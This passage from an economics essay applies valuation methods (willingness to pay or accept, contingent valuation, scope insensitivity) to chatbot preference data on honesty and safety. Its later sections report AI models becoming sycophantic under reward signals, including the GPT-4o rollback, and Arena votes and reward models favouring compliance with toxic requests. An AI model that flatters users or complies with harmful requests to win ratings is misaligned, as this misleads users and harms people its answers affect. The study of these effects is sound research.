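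The gap therefore probably has several causes, whose importance varies with the good. Loss aversion, caution and bargaining habits are all plausible causes of the gap for mugs, but we should expect a large gap for essential goods even from someone with none of these tendencies.

### Valuing the whole biosphere

In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1997) tried to value ecosystem services, which are both essential and abundant. They looked at 17 services, such as pollination and water supply, in 16 types of environment. For each, they took values from published studies, mostly per hectare, and multiplied them by the area. The total was between 16 and 54 trillion dollars a year, with an average of 33 trillion.

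Toman (1998), in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, objected that such a calculation confuses marginal value with total value. It is like treating a household's water bill as the value of having water at all. The price of the last hectare of wetland, like the price of the last litre of water, depends on how much is left.

The figure of $33 trillion a year can't be a WTP for the whole biosphere, because the world's output at the time was only about $18 trillion a year, and people can't pay more than they have. As a WTA it is far too low, since no income would be of any use without food or breathable air. Costanza and colleagues acknowledged that the total value of ecosystems is in one sense infinite, and they presented their figure as a minimum. But adding up local values can overstate the value of some services. For example, tourists will pay a lot to see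 one unspoiled reef, but they wouldn't pay that much for each of the world's reefs.

Estimates like these are more useful for particular decisions. If a government is deciding whether to drain one marsh among many, the value per hectare is roughly the right number to use.

### Paying people to go without

Researchers can measure the total value of online services because they can actually take them away. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked people to choose between keeping a free service and giving it up for a set period in exchange for money. By varying the amount, they estimated how much the typical person would need to be paid to give up the service.

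In surveys, the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 for email, $3,600 for digital maps, and only about $320 for social media. All of these services are free, so their prices don't reflect these values.

The researchers asked about losing all search engines at once. A person who lost only one could switch to another within seconds and would need little compensation. The amounts for search were hypothetical, and few people can accurately imagine a year without it. For Facebook, the researchers made the choice real for a small random share of participants, who had to stay off the site for a month to get their money. The median user wanted about 48 dollars for the month.

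Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, applied the approach to generative AI. American users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Multiplied by 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion a year.

This is the value of the whole service, with whatever honesty it has, and we can't tell from it how much of that value depends on honesty. Nor does it set an upper limit on the harm dishonesty could do. A user who finds out that her chatbot makes up doses can stop using it, and from then on she loses at most what the service was worth to her, but if she never finds out, she may take the wrong dose and lose far more than 98 dollars a month.

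### What a pairwise choice measures

An annotator who compares two answers owns neither of them, and she neither pays for the better one nor receives money for accepting the worse one. Her position is closest to that of a third group in the mug experiments, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving cash. These people preferred the mug until the cash reached about 3 dollars, so they valued it about as much as buyers did, even though, like the owners, they would end up with either a mug or money.

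Economists call this amount the choice equivalent. Lunn and Lunn compared it with WTA and WTP and found that people who cared little for the good asked for proportionally more when selling it, while people who liked it a lot offered proportionally less when buying. Experienced traders might behave this way if they hoped to meet a keener buyer or a cheaper seller later. An annotator has nobody to bargain with, so these habits should not affect her choices, which is an advantage of comparisons over prices.

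Comparisons may also leave out a real loss. A user who has relied on honest answers for a year may experience a false one as a loss, while an annotator comparing two unfamiliar answers has no such history. If loss aversion is part of what people value and not a mistake, the annotator's choices will understate how bad the false answer is for the user.

Avoiding ownership effects does not remove the gap that Hanemann described. If the woman in the water example must choose between good water with an income of 100 and bad water with a higher income, she will take the bad water only if the income is at least 10,000. Her choice equivalent is 9,900, the same as her WTA. So choices between two bundles can reveal the full size of a loss if one bundle combines the loss with enough of something else to make up for it.

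Pairs of chatbot answers seldom meet either condition. Suppose the value of an answer is its style multiplied by its honesty, and both start at 1. If honesty falls to 0.99, a style of 1.01 makes up for it. At that rate, a style of 1.99 would make up for a fall in honesty to 0.01, but the style actually needed is 100.

No answer has a hundred times the style of another. If the best-written false answer in the dataset has a style of 3, annotators who notice the falsehood will nearly always reject it, and the developer learns only that three times the style is not enough to make up for the falsehood. Such pairs are still worth including because they rule out the estimate of 1.99.

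A developer also cannot multiply the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected by a standard ratio to find out what users would need in return for losing honesty. The ratio between what people demand to give up a good and what they would pay to gain it varies too much between goods, and it also varies between people. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, people who would pay more for a lottery ticket did not generally ask for more to give it up. The developer would have to ask users about the loss itself.

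## Answers that ignore quantity, cost nothing or speak for the public

Because comparisons reveal little about the loss of a shared property, a developer might ask people directly what an honest chatbot is worth to them. Economists have asked the public such questions for decades, mostly about nature and safety, and have learned to be wary of the answers. People sometimes offer about as much for a small improvement as for one a hundred times larger, or name an amount they would not actually pay. They may also answer for society when the researcher meant to ask about their own wishes.

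### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Waterfowl die when they land on ponds of waste oil. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two American shopping malls how much they would pay to have the ponds along one migration route covered. Each visitor read one of three figures for how many birds the covers would save.

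| Birds saved | People asked | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Offers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise. Based on the reported spread, the true average offer for the largest programme could be anywhere from $21 less to $37 more than for the smallest. People may therefore be willing to pay somewhat more to save more birds. But if they valued every bird as much as each of the first 2,000, they would have offered about $8,000 to save 200,000.

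The value of each extra unit normally falls somewhat, as it did with the household's later litres of water. But here the first 2,000 birds were worth $80 and the other 198,000 only $8 in total. An analyst who scales up from the first row would value 200,000 birds at $8,000, while one who scales down from the last row would value 2,000 birds at 88 cents. Insensitivity to quantity can therefore make a value too high or too low, depending on which quantity the researcher asked about.

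Exxon paid for this research because it expected to face such a survey in court, although the researchers say the company influenced neither their topics nor their methods. The US agency NOAA, which had to write the rules for oil spill damages, then asked a panel of experts whether such surveys could be trusted. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found the bird result hard to reconcile with rational choice. They also reported a defence of it, which is that respondents may have thought of both programmes as saving a tiny share of the population, because they had read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of it and 200,000 were "about 2%". That would explain why the offers were equal, but not why people would pay $80 to save so small a share.

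Critics can also point to the study's methods. Respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves and had to come up with a sum without help. The researchers excluded 29% of the responses, including protests, extreme sums and answers that were not numbers. Carson complains that people picture a contingent valuation survey as someone in a shopping mall asking what a sea otter is worth, but the questionnaire for the Alaskan spill ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs.

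### Parts, wholes and small risks

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch described a related problem, called embedding, in 1992. They asked some people what they would pay for a broad package of environmental services, then how much of that sum was for disaster preparedness, and then how much of that was for rescue equipment and staff. Other people started with one of the narrower items. The typical sum for rescue equipment and staff varied by a factor of 8 to 16, and was lowest among people who started with the broad package.

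Carson replies that economic theory predicts such effects. Someone who has already agreed to pay for one good has less money left for the next, and perhaps less need of it. He compares this to politics, where it matters a great deal who sets the order of projects.

Peter Diamond and colleagues proposed a test that allows for this. One group says what it would pay for a cup of coffee, a second what it would pay for a doughnut if it already had the coffee, and a third what it would pay for both. The first two amounts should add up to the third. Few surveys of public goods have included this test. One survey passed when the researchers divided the good into two parts but failed with three parts, and another failed with four.

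Ordinary purchases can fail this test too. Ian Bateman and colleagues ran it with restaurant food, under rules that rewarded truthful bids, and people failed in three of four cases. In a similar experiment, people offered 2.40 Canadian dollars for a pack of orange juice when they valued it first, but 1.67 after valuing larger bundles that contained it. They could not end up with both the juice and a bundle, so the order should not have mattered. The problem is therefore not unique to surveys, though that does not help a developer who needs a number.

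Ignoring quantity is harder to justify when the risks are small, because in theory the amount people will pay should be nearly proportional to the reduction in risk. If a user would pay 10 cents a month to cut invented doses from 10 to 9 in every 100,000 answers, she should pay close to 50 cents to cut them from 10 to 5, since that reduction is five times as large and neither sum makes a noticeable difference to her budget. In a 1999 review, James Hammitt and John Graham showed that surveys about the risk of death have often failed to find anything near this proportion. A developer who asked users to value a lower failure rate could expect the same problem.

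One explanation is that people are expressing an attitude in dollars. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average sums people offered for 16 environmental and health issues closely followed their ratings of each threat's importance. Someone who thinks saving birds is important has no reason to think it a hundred times more important when there are a hundred times as many birds to save. Another explanation is that people pay for the "warm glow" of having done something good, which a small programme provides as well as a large one.

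Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments. The results generally did not fit the warm glow explanation, the idea that people think of their answer as a contribution, or the idea that they keep a fixed budget for each kind of cause. They fitted better with prominence, roughly the idea that people judge a good by its most conspicuous features and neglect the rest. If that is right, presenting the numbers more clearly should help people take quantity into account.

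### What the panel asked for and what later surveys found

Arrow and colleagues recommended interviewing people in person and having them vote yes or no on a stated tax. Just before the vote, the interviewer should remind people of similar places that remain undamaged. People should also keep in mind what else they could do with the money. Afterwards, the interviewer should ask why they voted as they did. The panel placed the burden of proof on the researchers and would call the findings unreliable if answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage. A court could use studies that met the panel's standards as the starting point for its assessment.

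Some later surveys have met that burden at least in part. The Deepwater Horizon survey described a larger set of injuries to some respondents than to others, and people were willing to pay more to prevent the larger set. A survey of American households by Christian Vossler and colleagues (2023) allows a closer look. Its respondents voted on taxes for cleaner rivers and lakes, on a scale from level 1 (natural) to level 6 (extremely degraded). Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, who gave the same survey to AI models, list what people were willing to pay per year for five years:

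| Improvement | Home watershed | A watershed elsewhere | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area improves by one level | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Every area reaches at least level 2 | $492 | $225 | $463 |
| Every area reaches at least level 3 | $217 | $95 | $207 |

People responded strongly to quality. They would pay about twice as much to reach level 2 as to reach level 3, and level 2 includes everything in level 3 and more. But they would pay no more to improve the whole region than to improve their home watershed, even though the region includes that watershed and is roughly 25 times as large. People could reasonably care mainly about the water near home, but we would still expect the rest of the region to add something, because the same households would pay $165 to improve a watershed elsewhere on its own. Watersheds vary in size, so the comparison is approximate. A survey can evidently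 pass a scope test on one dimension, such as quality, and fail on another, such as area.

Economists repeated the debate in 2012, in one issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Jerry Hausman called embedding and scope probably the most intractable problems and wrote that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". He concluded that the surveys deserve "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems. He preferred to rely on experts who estimate the cost of repairing the damage, or on elected politicians.

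Carson answered that much of what looks irrational in surveys also appears in markets, where economists don't usually dismiss people's choices. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, reviewed the research published between the two oil spills and offered criteria readers could use to judge validity. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted but did not claim that the debate was over.

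Carson's parallel with markets is a persuasive defence of respondents, who behave no more strangely in surveys than in shops, but a weaker defence of the values estimated from their answers. If real purchases also depend on the order in which people consider things, neither surveys nor purchases give a value that holds across all the questions we might ask. The safest course for a developer is to ask about the change she has to decide on, and not to scale the answer up or down.

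Annotators have one advantage over the visitors to the malls, because they see two answers side by side. If one answer contains a single invented dose and the other contains five, annotators who notice them all are very unlikely to treat the answers as equal. Arrow and colleagues considered asking each respondent about several sizes of damage but rejected the idea, because people might make their answers consistent without making them more realistic. A comparison has a similar limit, since it shows that five invented doses are worse than one but not how much worse.

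### When saying yes costs nothing

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment in which people said they would pay significantly more for membership of an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance to join. In Montana, more people said they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn than donated when researchers asked for cash. But those who donated gave about as much as the others had promised, so the error was mostly in how many people said yes.

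The size of the bias varies. In three experiments with deer hunting permits, surveys overstated real payments by 25%, by 33% and not at all, according to the foreword to the bird study. A survey about strawberries at first seemed to match real sales, but other economists reanalysed the data and found that it sometimes overstated the quantity people would buy by as much as half. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies and found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35, with a few much higher ratios. In 2019, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found an average overstatement of about 21% for consumer goods.

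These errors are moderate, and smaller than many of the gaps between WTA and WTP in the last section. But researchers can measure the bias only where they can also collect real payments, which is easiest for goods like hunting permits and strawberries. They can't sell a respondent the absence of an oil spill or of dishonest chatbots, so they can't check whether she would actually pay for it.

### Why a vote can reward the truth

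The panel favoured a yes-or-no vote partly because of the incentives it creates. Suppose a policy is worth $v$ dollars to a voter and would cost her $D$ dollars in tax, and that a yes from her makes the policy more likely by a small probability $\varepsilon$. Voting yes instead of no changes what she can expect to gain by

$$\varepsilon\,(v - D)$$

This is positive if the policy is worth more to her than it costs and negative if it is worth less. As long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero, however small, she does best by voting according to her true value. Economists call a question with this property incentive compatible. They call a survey consequential if respondents believe their answers may affect what happens and what they pay.

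If $\varepsilon$ is zero, she does no better by telling the truth than by saying anything else. Carson gives further conditions under which it is best to answer truthfully. The government must be able to make people pay. If payment is voluntary, someone who wants a fund for birds can vote yes to get it started and later give nothing. The offer must also be a single take-it-or-leave-it choice with no effect on later offers. Otherwise, a voter who values the policy at $60 may refuse to pay $50 in the hope of getting it for $30.

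An open-ended question has none of these protections. A respondent who would pay $30 can say $1,000 if she wants the government to act, because she won't have to pay that amount. Arrow and colleagues expected answers to such questions to be erratic and biased.

But yes-or-no questions have their own faults. Hofstetter, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain in *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* that people who are unsure what something is worth may take the stated price as a hint, so a high price can raise their estimate. Practitioners have long known that the share of people who say yes may stay well above zero however high the price. In one survey about the Grand Canyon, yes-or-no questions gave an average value of $91, compared with $32 for open questions. Real donations can show a similar gap. When researchers asked for money for wind power,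 yes-or-no requests gave an average value of $86, compared with $36 for a card with a range of amounts.

The incentive to tell the truth may also be too weak to matter. If the policy is worth $30 to a voter but would cost her $50, and her vote changes the chance that it passes by one in a thousand, a false yes costs her two cents on average. A wish to please the interviewer could easily outweigh that.

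Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, show that using real money does not always make people's answers better predictors of their choices. Some participants stated what they would pay for each snack in a set, under the random-price procedure from the mug experiments. Others rated the snacks from 0 to 4, with no reward for accuracy. Everyone then chose between two of the snacks at a time, and the ratings predicted these choices better than the stated prices did.

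The procedure is hard to understand, and here too it gives people little incentive to answer accurately. With prices drawn at random between 0 and 4 dollars, someone who overstates the value of a snack by 50 cents loses only about 3 cents on average, even if that snack is the one drawn. People also have little reason to misrepresent how much they like a biscuit. They may have some reason to do so with honesty or clean rivers, to impress others or make a point, so the result may not apply to moral goods.

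### Reminders, oaths and certainty

Researchers have tried to reduce the bias both before and after people answer. Before asking, they may remind respondents of their budgets, warn them that others tend to overstate what they would pay, explain how the answers will influence a decision, or ask for honesty, sometimes with a signed oath. Hofstetter and colleagues call the results mixed and find this unsurprising, since words alone may not change what people do.

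The most common correction made after the question is to ask people who said yes how sure they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 10, and count only the surest as yes. According to Loomis (2014), this can bring stated payments down to the level of actual cash contributions. But the analyst has to choose a cutoff for certainty. If data on real payments are available, she can choose the cutoff that reproduces them. Otherwise, she has to borrow one from another good and hope it fits. Arrow and colleagues doubted that any automatic correction was possible.

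Making the survey consequential has a better foundation in theory, because it changes what respondents stand to gain. Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, call it an emerging paradigm. On this view, whether people believe their answers count matters more than whether they pay on the spot. Developers can use this remedy too, because they can truthfully tell annotators that their choices will help to train a chatbot.

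An ordinary comparison already resembles the recommended vote, because it has two options and no room for bargaining. An annotator who wants the better answer to win therefore has no reason to pick the other one. But she may not care which one wins, since she may never use the chatbot. If her employer pays her for agreeing with her colleagues, she earns the most by picking the answer she expects them to pick.

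Hypothetical bias is a greater concern for the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected. They rescale the sums by the standard deviation, which would remove the error if an annotator doubled every sum. But if she doubled the sums for honesty and not those for style, honesty would still look twice as important, relative to style, as it is to her.

The bias may also be additive, as in the model of Hofstetter and colleagues, where people add some amount to their true willingness to pay. Suppose a style improvement is worth 1 dollar to an annotator and removing an invented dose is worth 4. If she adds 2 dollars to each, she states 3 and 6, so removing the dose appears only twice as valuable as improving the style, instead of four times. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this, because adding the same amount to every sum leaves the standard deviation unchanged. For training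 a chatbot, this error in relative value matters more than the general exaggeration.

### Answering as a consumer or as a citizen

The philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in a remote Californian valley. As consumers, many of them would have liked to visit the resort, and few wanted to visit the valley as wilderness. Yet nearly all opposed the plan because, as citizens, they thought it wrong to build there.

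People's stated payments show signs of both roles. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, people offered somewhat more to prevent harm caused by humans than harm from natural causes, which they would have no reason to do if they were only buying an outcome. In a separate study, *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a psychological model of moral norms explained what people would pay for a better environment, except when the researchers described the payment as a tax. The form of payment may therefore partly determine which role people take.

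Concern for others can also be about who benefits. In a survey about harbour porpoises, 76% of respondents would pay a tax to protect the animals if people could see them, but only 68% would after reading that people rarely or never did. Some of the support was apparently for the sake of those who would enjoy seeing them.

Concern for others can lower the value people place on a public good as well as raise it. Messer and colleagues had groups of three people state the highest tax at which they would vote for a project, with real money at stake. When the project was worth $8 to everyone, they named $8.14 on average. People who would gain $8 while the others gained only $2 and $5 named $7.78, which suggests that they did not want to impose a loss on the others. People who would gain only $2 named $2.64 when the others would gain more.

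It is also hard to decide whether to include such concern in the total. If a cleaner river is worth $10 to a fisherman and $5 to a neighbour who is glad for him, adding the two sums counts part of the fisherman's benefit twice. But if the neighbour thinks it is wrong to poison rivers whether or not anyone fishes in them, leaving out her $5 would ignore something she values.

### What "better" leaves out

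Annotators face the same choice of roles, usually without anyone pointing it out. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot for ten customer reviews to post under invented names. One answer supplies them, and the other offers to write a note asking real customers for reviews. The first is better for the owner, but the second is better for people who use reviews to choose a restaurant. To pick the better answer, an annotator must decide whose interests count.

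Suppose the fake reviews are better by 1 point for the owner and worse by 0.01 points for each of 1,000 readers. An annotator who thinks only of the owner scores the fake reviews 1 point higher, while one who counts everybody gets a difference of 1 − 10 = −9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of annotators who think only of the owner choose the fake reviews, and almost none of those who count everybody do. If 32% of annotators count everybody, the overall split is 50 to 50, and the reward model scores the two answers as equally good, which neither group believes. The result would change with the mix of annotators even if nobody's values changed.

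*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that comparisons don't let annotators separate their personal preferences from their view of a public good. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then reduced their judgements to a single reward. We can't tell from that reward how much an annotator disliked a false answer for her own sake and how much for other people's.

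Even the answer to the painkiller question can affect someone other than the user. If a father asks about medicine for his child, the child bears the risk of an invented dose. An annotator who imagines herself as the user may think of the child, but only if the prompt mentions one. She is even less likely to think of people outside the conversation, such as the readers of the fake reviews.

A developer could borrow the panel's follow-up question and ask annotators why they chose an answer. She could also ask them which answer they would want for themselves and, separately, which answer a chatbot should give, considering everyone it affects. The second question encourages people to answer as citizens, but they can easily sound more principled than they are when they use a chatbot themselves. Asking the two questions separately at least keeps the developer from mixing people's answers as users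 and as citizens in unknown proportions.

### Errors in opposite directions

Direct questions about honesty are therefore likely to exaggerate its value, because people can say that honesty matters without giving anything up, and saying so makes a good impression. Comparisons are more likely to understate its value, because annotators overlook lapses and may ignore the people outside the conversation whom a lapse harms. Replacing comparisons with direct questions can still produce a worse estimate.

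In the earlier example, honesty had a true weight of 4 and style a weight of 1. When annotators missed 30% of lapses in honesty, comparisons gave honesty a weight of about 1.6, too low by a factor of 2.5. If a direct question led people to overstate honesty threefold relative to style, it would give a weight of 12, which is too high by a factor of 3 and so less accurate than the comparisons. But when annotators missed half of the lapses, comparisons gave a weight of 1.05, too low by a factor of 3.8, so the direct question would be more accurate.

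A developer who knew the direction of both errors could use the two figures as limits. In the first case, she would conclude that the weight of honesty lies between 1.6 and 12, a wide range but enough to establish that a lapse matters more than a unit of style. But she can't assume the directions. The annotator who added 2 dollars to every payment made honesty look less important relative to style, not more. And a user who offers the same 10 cents to prevent one invented dose or a hundred will seem to place a high value on preventing each dose when asked about one, and hardly any when asked about a hundred.

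## What human preference data show about honesty and safety

If comparisons undervalue honesty and safety because both are abundant, the answers people compare in real data should seldom differ in honesty or safety, and people should care a great deal when the answers do differ. A low weight on honesty or safety is weaker evidence on its own, since people may also have missed the lapses or wanted something other than the safe answer.

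*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Each participant first said how important seven properties were to her. She then held about six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and she scored every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards she rated how well her favourite answer did on each property and how much that property had influenced her choice.

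### Stated importance, reasons and ratings

| Property | Stated importance | Reason for the choice | Performance of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Fit with the user's values | 54.2 | 67.0 | 74.2 |

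Safety had the highest score for performance, as we would expect of an abundant good. Participants gave it less weight as a reason for their preferences than they did in the abstract, but the same was true of nearly every other property. The drop was 8.4 points for safety, 9.3 for factuality and 10.0 for diversity. These averages exclude replies that a property did not apply. If we count those replies as the lowest possible score, the drop for safety grows to about 14 points, but creativity also drops by about 14 and diversity by about 17.

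Safety does stand out in the last two columns, scoring 13 points lower as a reason for choosing an answer than as a description of the chosen answer. The next largest gap is 7 points, for fit with the user's values, and the other five are below 3. People apparently saw that their favourite answer was safe but didn't choose it for that reason, as we would expect if safe answers were abundant. But they judged performance only for the answer they chose, so we don't know whether the rejected answers were equally safe.

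Chen and colleagues also estimated how features of the text were related to the ratings, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for differences between models. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.93, and refusal language such as "as an AI" with a decrease of 2.14. Caution phrases such as "please note" and "consult a" made almost no difference (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16).

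The study shows that people don't reward cautious wording, but that last figure does not measure how much they value safety. Answers with more caution phrases did not seem safer to participants (the association was −0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If both painkiller answers included advice to consult a pharmacist, they would get the same caution score even if one of them gave an invented dose. The stand-in for factuality is no better. It counts numbers and capitalised words, so an invented dose would raise it.

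The weight on length should also be interpreted with care. Participants thought longer answers were more factual. The median answer had only 57 words, so they may often have been right that a longer one contained more information. An extra paragraph may not help as much when both answers already fill a page.

The priority people said they gave safety did show up in their ratings when Chen and colleagues measured safety differently. They gave each model a safety score based on how other participants had perceived its answers. People who gave safety a higher priority rated models with high safety scores relatively higher. With each standard deviation increase in priority, a given advantage in perceived safety added 0.88 more points to a model's rating. The average effect across all seven properties was 0.85 points, and it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong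 property.

So people's statements about safety were meaningful. But this analysis detects only differences in how much people care about safety, so it would find no effect if everybody cared intensely and equally.

PRISM participants rated answers rather than choosing between them, and people may notice different things when they rate than when they choose. In one example from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who had ranked two answers explained how they differed, while people who had rated them mostly explained what was good about each. A rater might therefore give both painkiller answers credit for honesty. That credit still cancels out, because Chen and colleagues compare her ratings within each prompt.

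### Rare differences in public votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena are choices between two answers, so they provide a more direct test. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. They had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared its verdicts with the votes. They summarise the result for each trait in a number they call strength:

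$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times d$$

Here $d$ is the share of pairs in which the answers differ in the trait, and $a$ is the share of those pairs in which voters chose the answer with more of the trait. Structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17. Factual correctness was third at 0.11, and confidence was at 0.10. Admitting uncertainty and refusing to answer were each at −0.05.

Because the formula multiplies by $d$, a trait that rarely differs between the two answers gets a low strength however much people care about it. Formatting differed in 7,082 of the 10,000 pairs, and voters chose the better structured answer in about 62% of them. Offensiveness differed in only 70 pairs, so its strength was just 0.005, even though voters chose the *more* offensive answer in about 87% of them. The low strength therefore doesn't mean that voters were indifferent to offensiveness. Many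 of the voters in those 70 pairs had presumably asked for something offensive.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed Arena votes with a measure that doesn't depend on rarity in this way. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

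Refusal therefore matters more than formatting by this measure but much less by the other, although both measures use Arena votes. Formatting varied in 45% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, and refusal varied in 16%. In the consumer researchers' terms, refusal is more important but formatting is more determinant.

So rarity can hide a strong preference, but here voters often preferred the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the clearest refusals and found that one answer had correctly declined a toxic request, while the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points, even in pairs where neither answer refused.

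A reward model trained on these votes learned the same preference. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. If the votes had contained no information about safety, the model should have scored near 25%, so it must have learned to score unsafe answers higher. Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the pattern was clearest. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other questions.

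Arena voters write their own prompts, so someone who asks for something harmful also judges the answers. They are choosing as consumers, in Sagoff's sense, and their votes are weak evidence of what they would want a chatbot to tell a stranger.

The strength of 0.11 for factual correctness is the best evidence in these votes that people reward accuracy, but the AI judge was not very good at recognising accuracy. Findeis and colleagues checked 101 pairs by hand. Among the pairs where both they and the judge saw a difference, they agreed on which answer was more factual only 64% of the time. The judge also tended to rate long, well-formatted and confident answers as more factual. If that is partly bias, voters who simply liked long answers would seem to be rewarding accuracy. Movva and colleagues' study can't settle the question because they removed most prompts with objectively correct answers.

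### Confidence and factual errors

Researchers have found that people mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers than experts did. The researchers also found that overall preference scores under-represented factuality.

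More recent analyses find a similar preference for confident answers, though not in every dataset. Movva and colleagues report that in HH-RLHF, the older Anthropic dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. In PRISM, where people often discussed abortion or religion, asserting a definite opinion lowers that chance by 8 points, but declining to give any opinion lowers it by 14. These users seem to want an answer that engages with the question without taking sides.

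This is awkward, because many of the same people had asked for more admissions of uncertainty. PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that 49% of them asked for truthfulness, more than twice as many as asked for anything else, and that people quite often wanted a model to admit when it wasn't sure. Safety came up in 21% of the descriptions. (The study notes that people may leave out what they take for granted, so a rarely mentioned property could still be an important one.)

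Someone can want a chatbot to admit ignorance and still prefer a correct answer to "I'm not sure". That choice conflicts with the wish only if the confident answer is wrong, and the data don't record whether it was. One feature in the Arena votes comes closer to a test. It describes a model claiming it can generate images when the other answer says it can't. Such claims lowered the chance of winning by only 3 percentage points. If most of them were false, voters hardly penalized models for false claims about their own abilities. However, Movva and colleagues warn that short descriptions like this one seldom capture a feature fully.

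*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* also checked the facts in 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. It identified 12 answers that made factual claims, and 9 of them contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until they caught it inventing things, while another dismissed accurate answers about covid vaccines as propaganda.

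Twelve answers are far too few for a reliable error rate. But if close to three quarters of factual answers contained errors, accuracy was not abundant in PRISM, so abundance can't be why people failed to reward it. They more likely failed to notice the errors, as the attention model predicts. Participants gave their chosen answers 79.2 out of 100 for factuality.

Two experts, two non-experts and an AI model judged every pair of answers in the MultiPref dataset. Findeis and colleagues found that the strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the AI model. Because they all judged the same pairs, a lack of variation within the pairs can't explain the difference. Experts clearly preferred longer answers too, but they may be better able to judge the content and so rely less on length.

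### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) looks for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset. GPT-4 labeled the answers for 24 features, such as whether an answer agreed with the user. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

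Two of the features measured agreement, one with views the user had stated and one with views the user had implied. The researchers warn that their separate estimates may be unreliable because the two effects were hard to separate in the data. The combined effect is better established than either part, as with the invented dose and the missing pharmacist suggestion.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

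An invented example shows how a second signal can reverse the outcome. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering one 2 points ahead. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer leads by

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Nobody has to change their mind about candour for this to happen.

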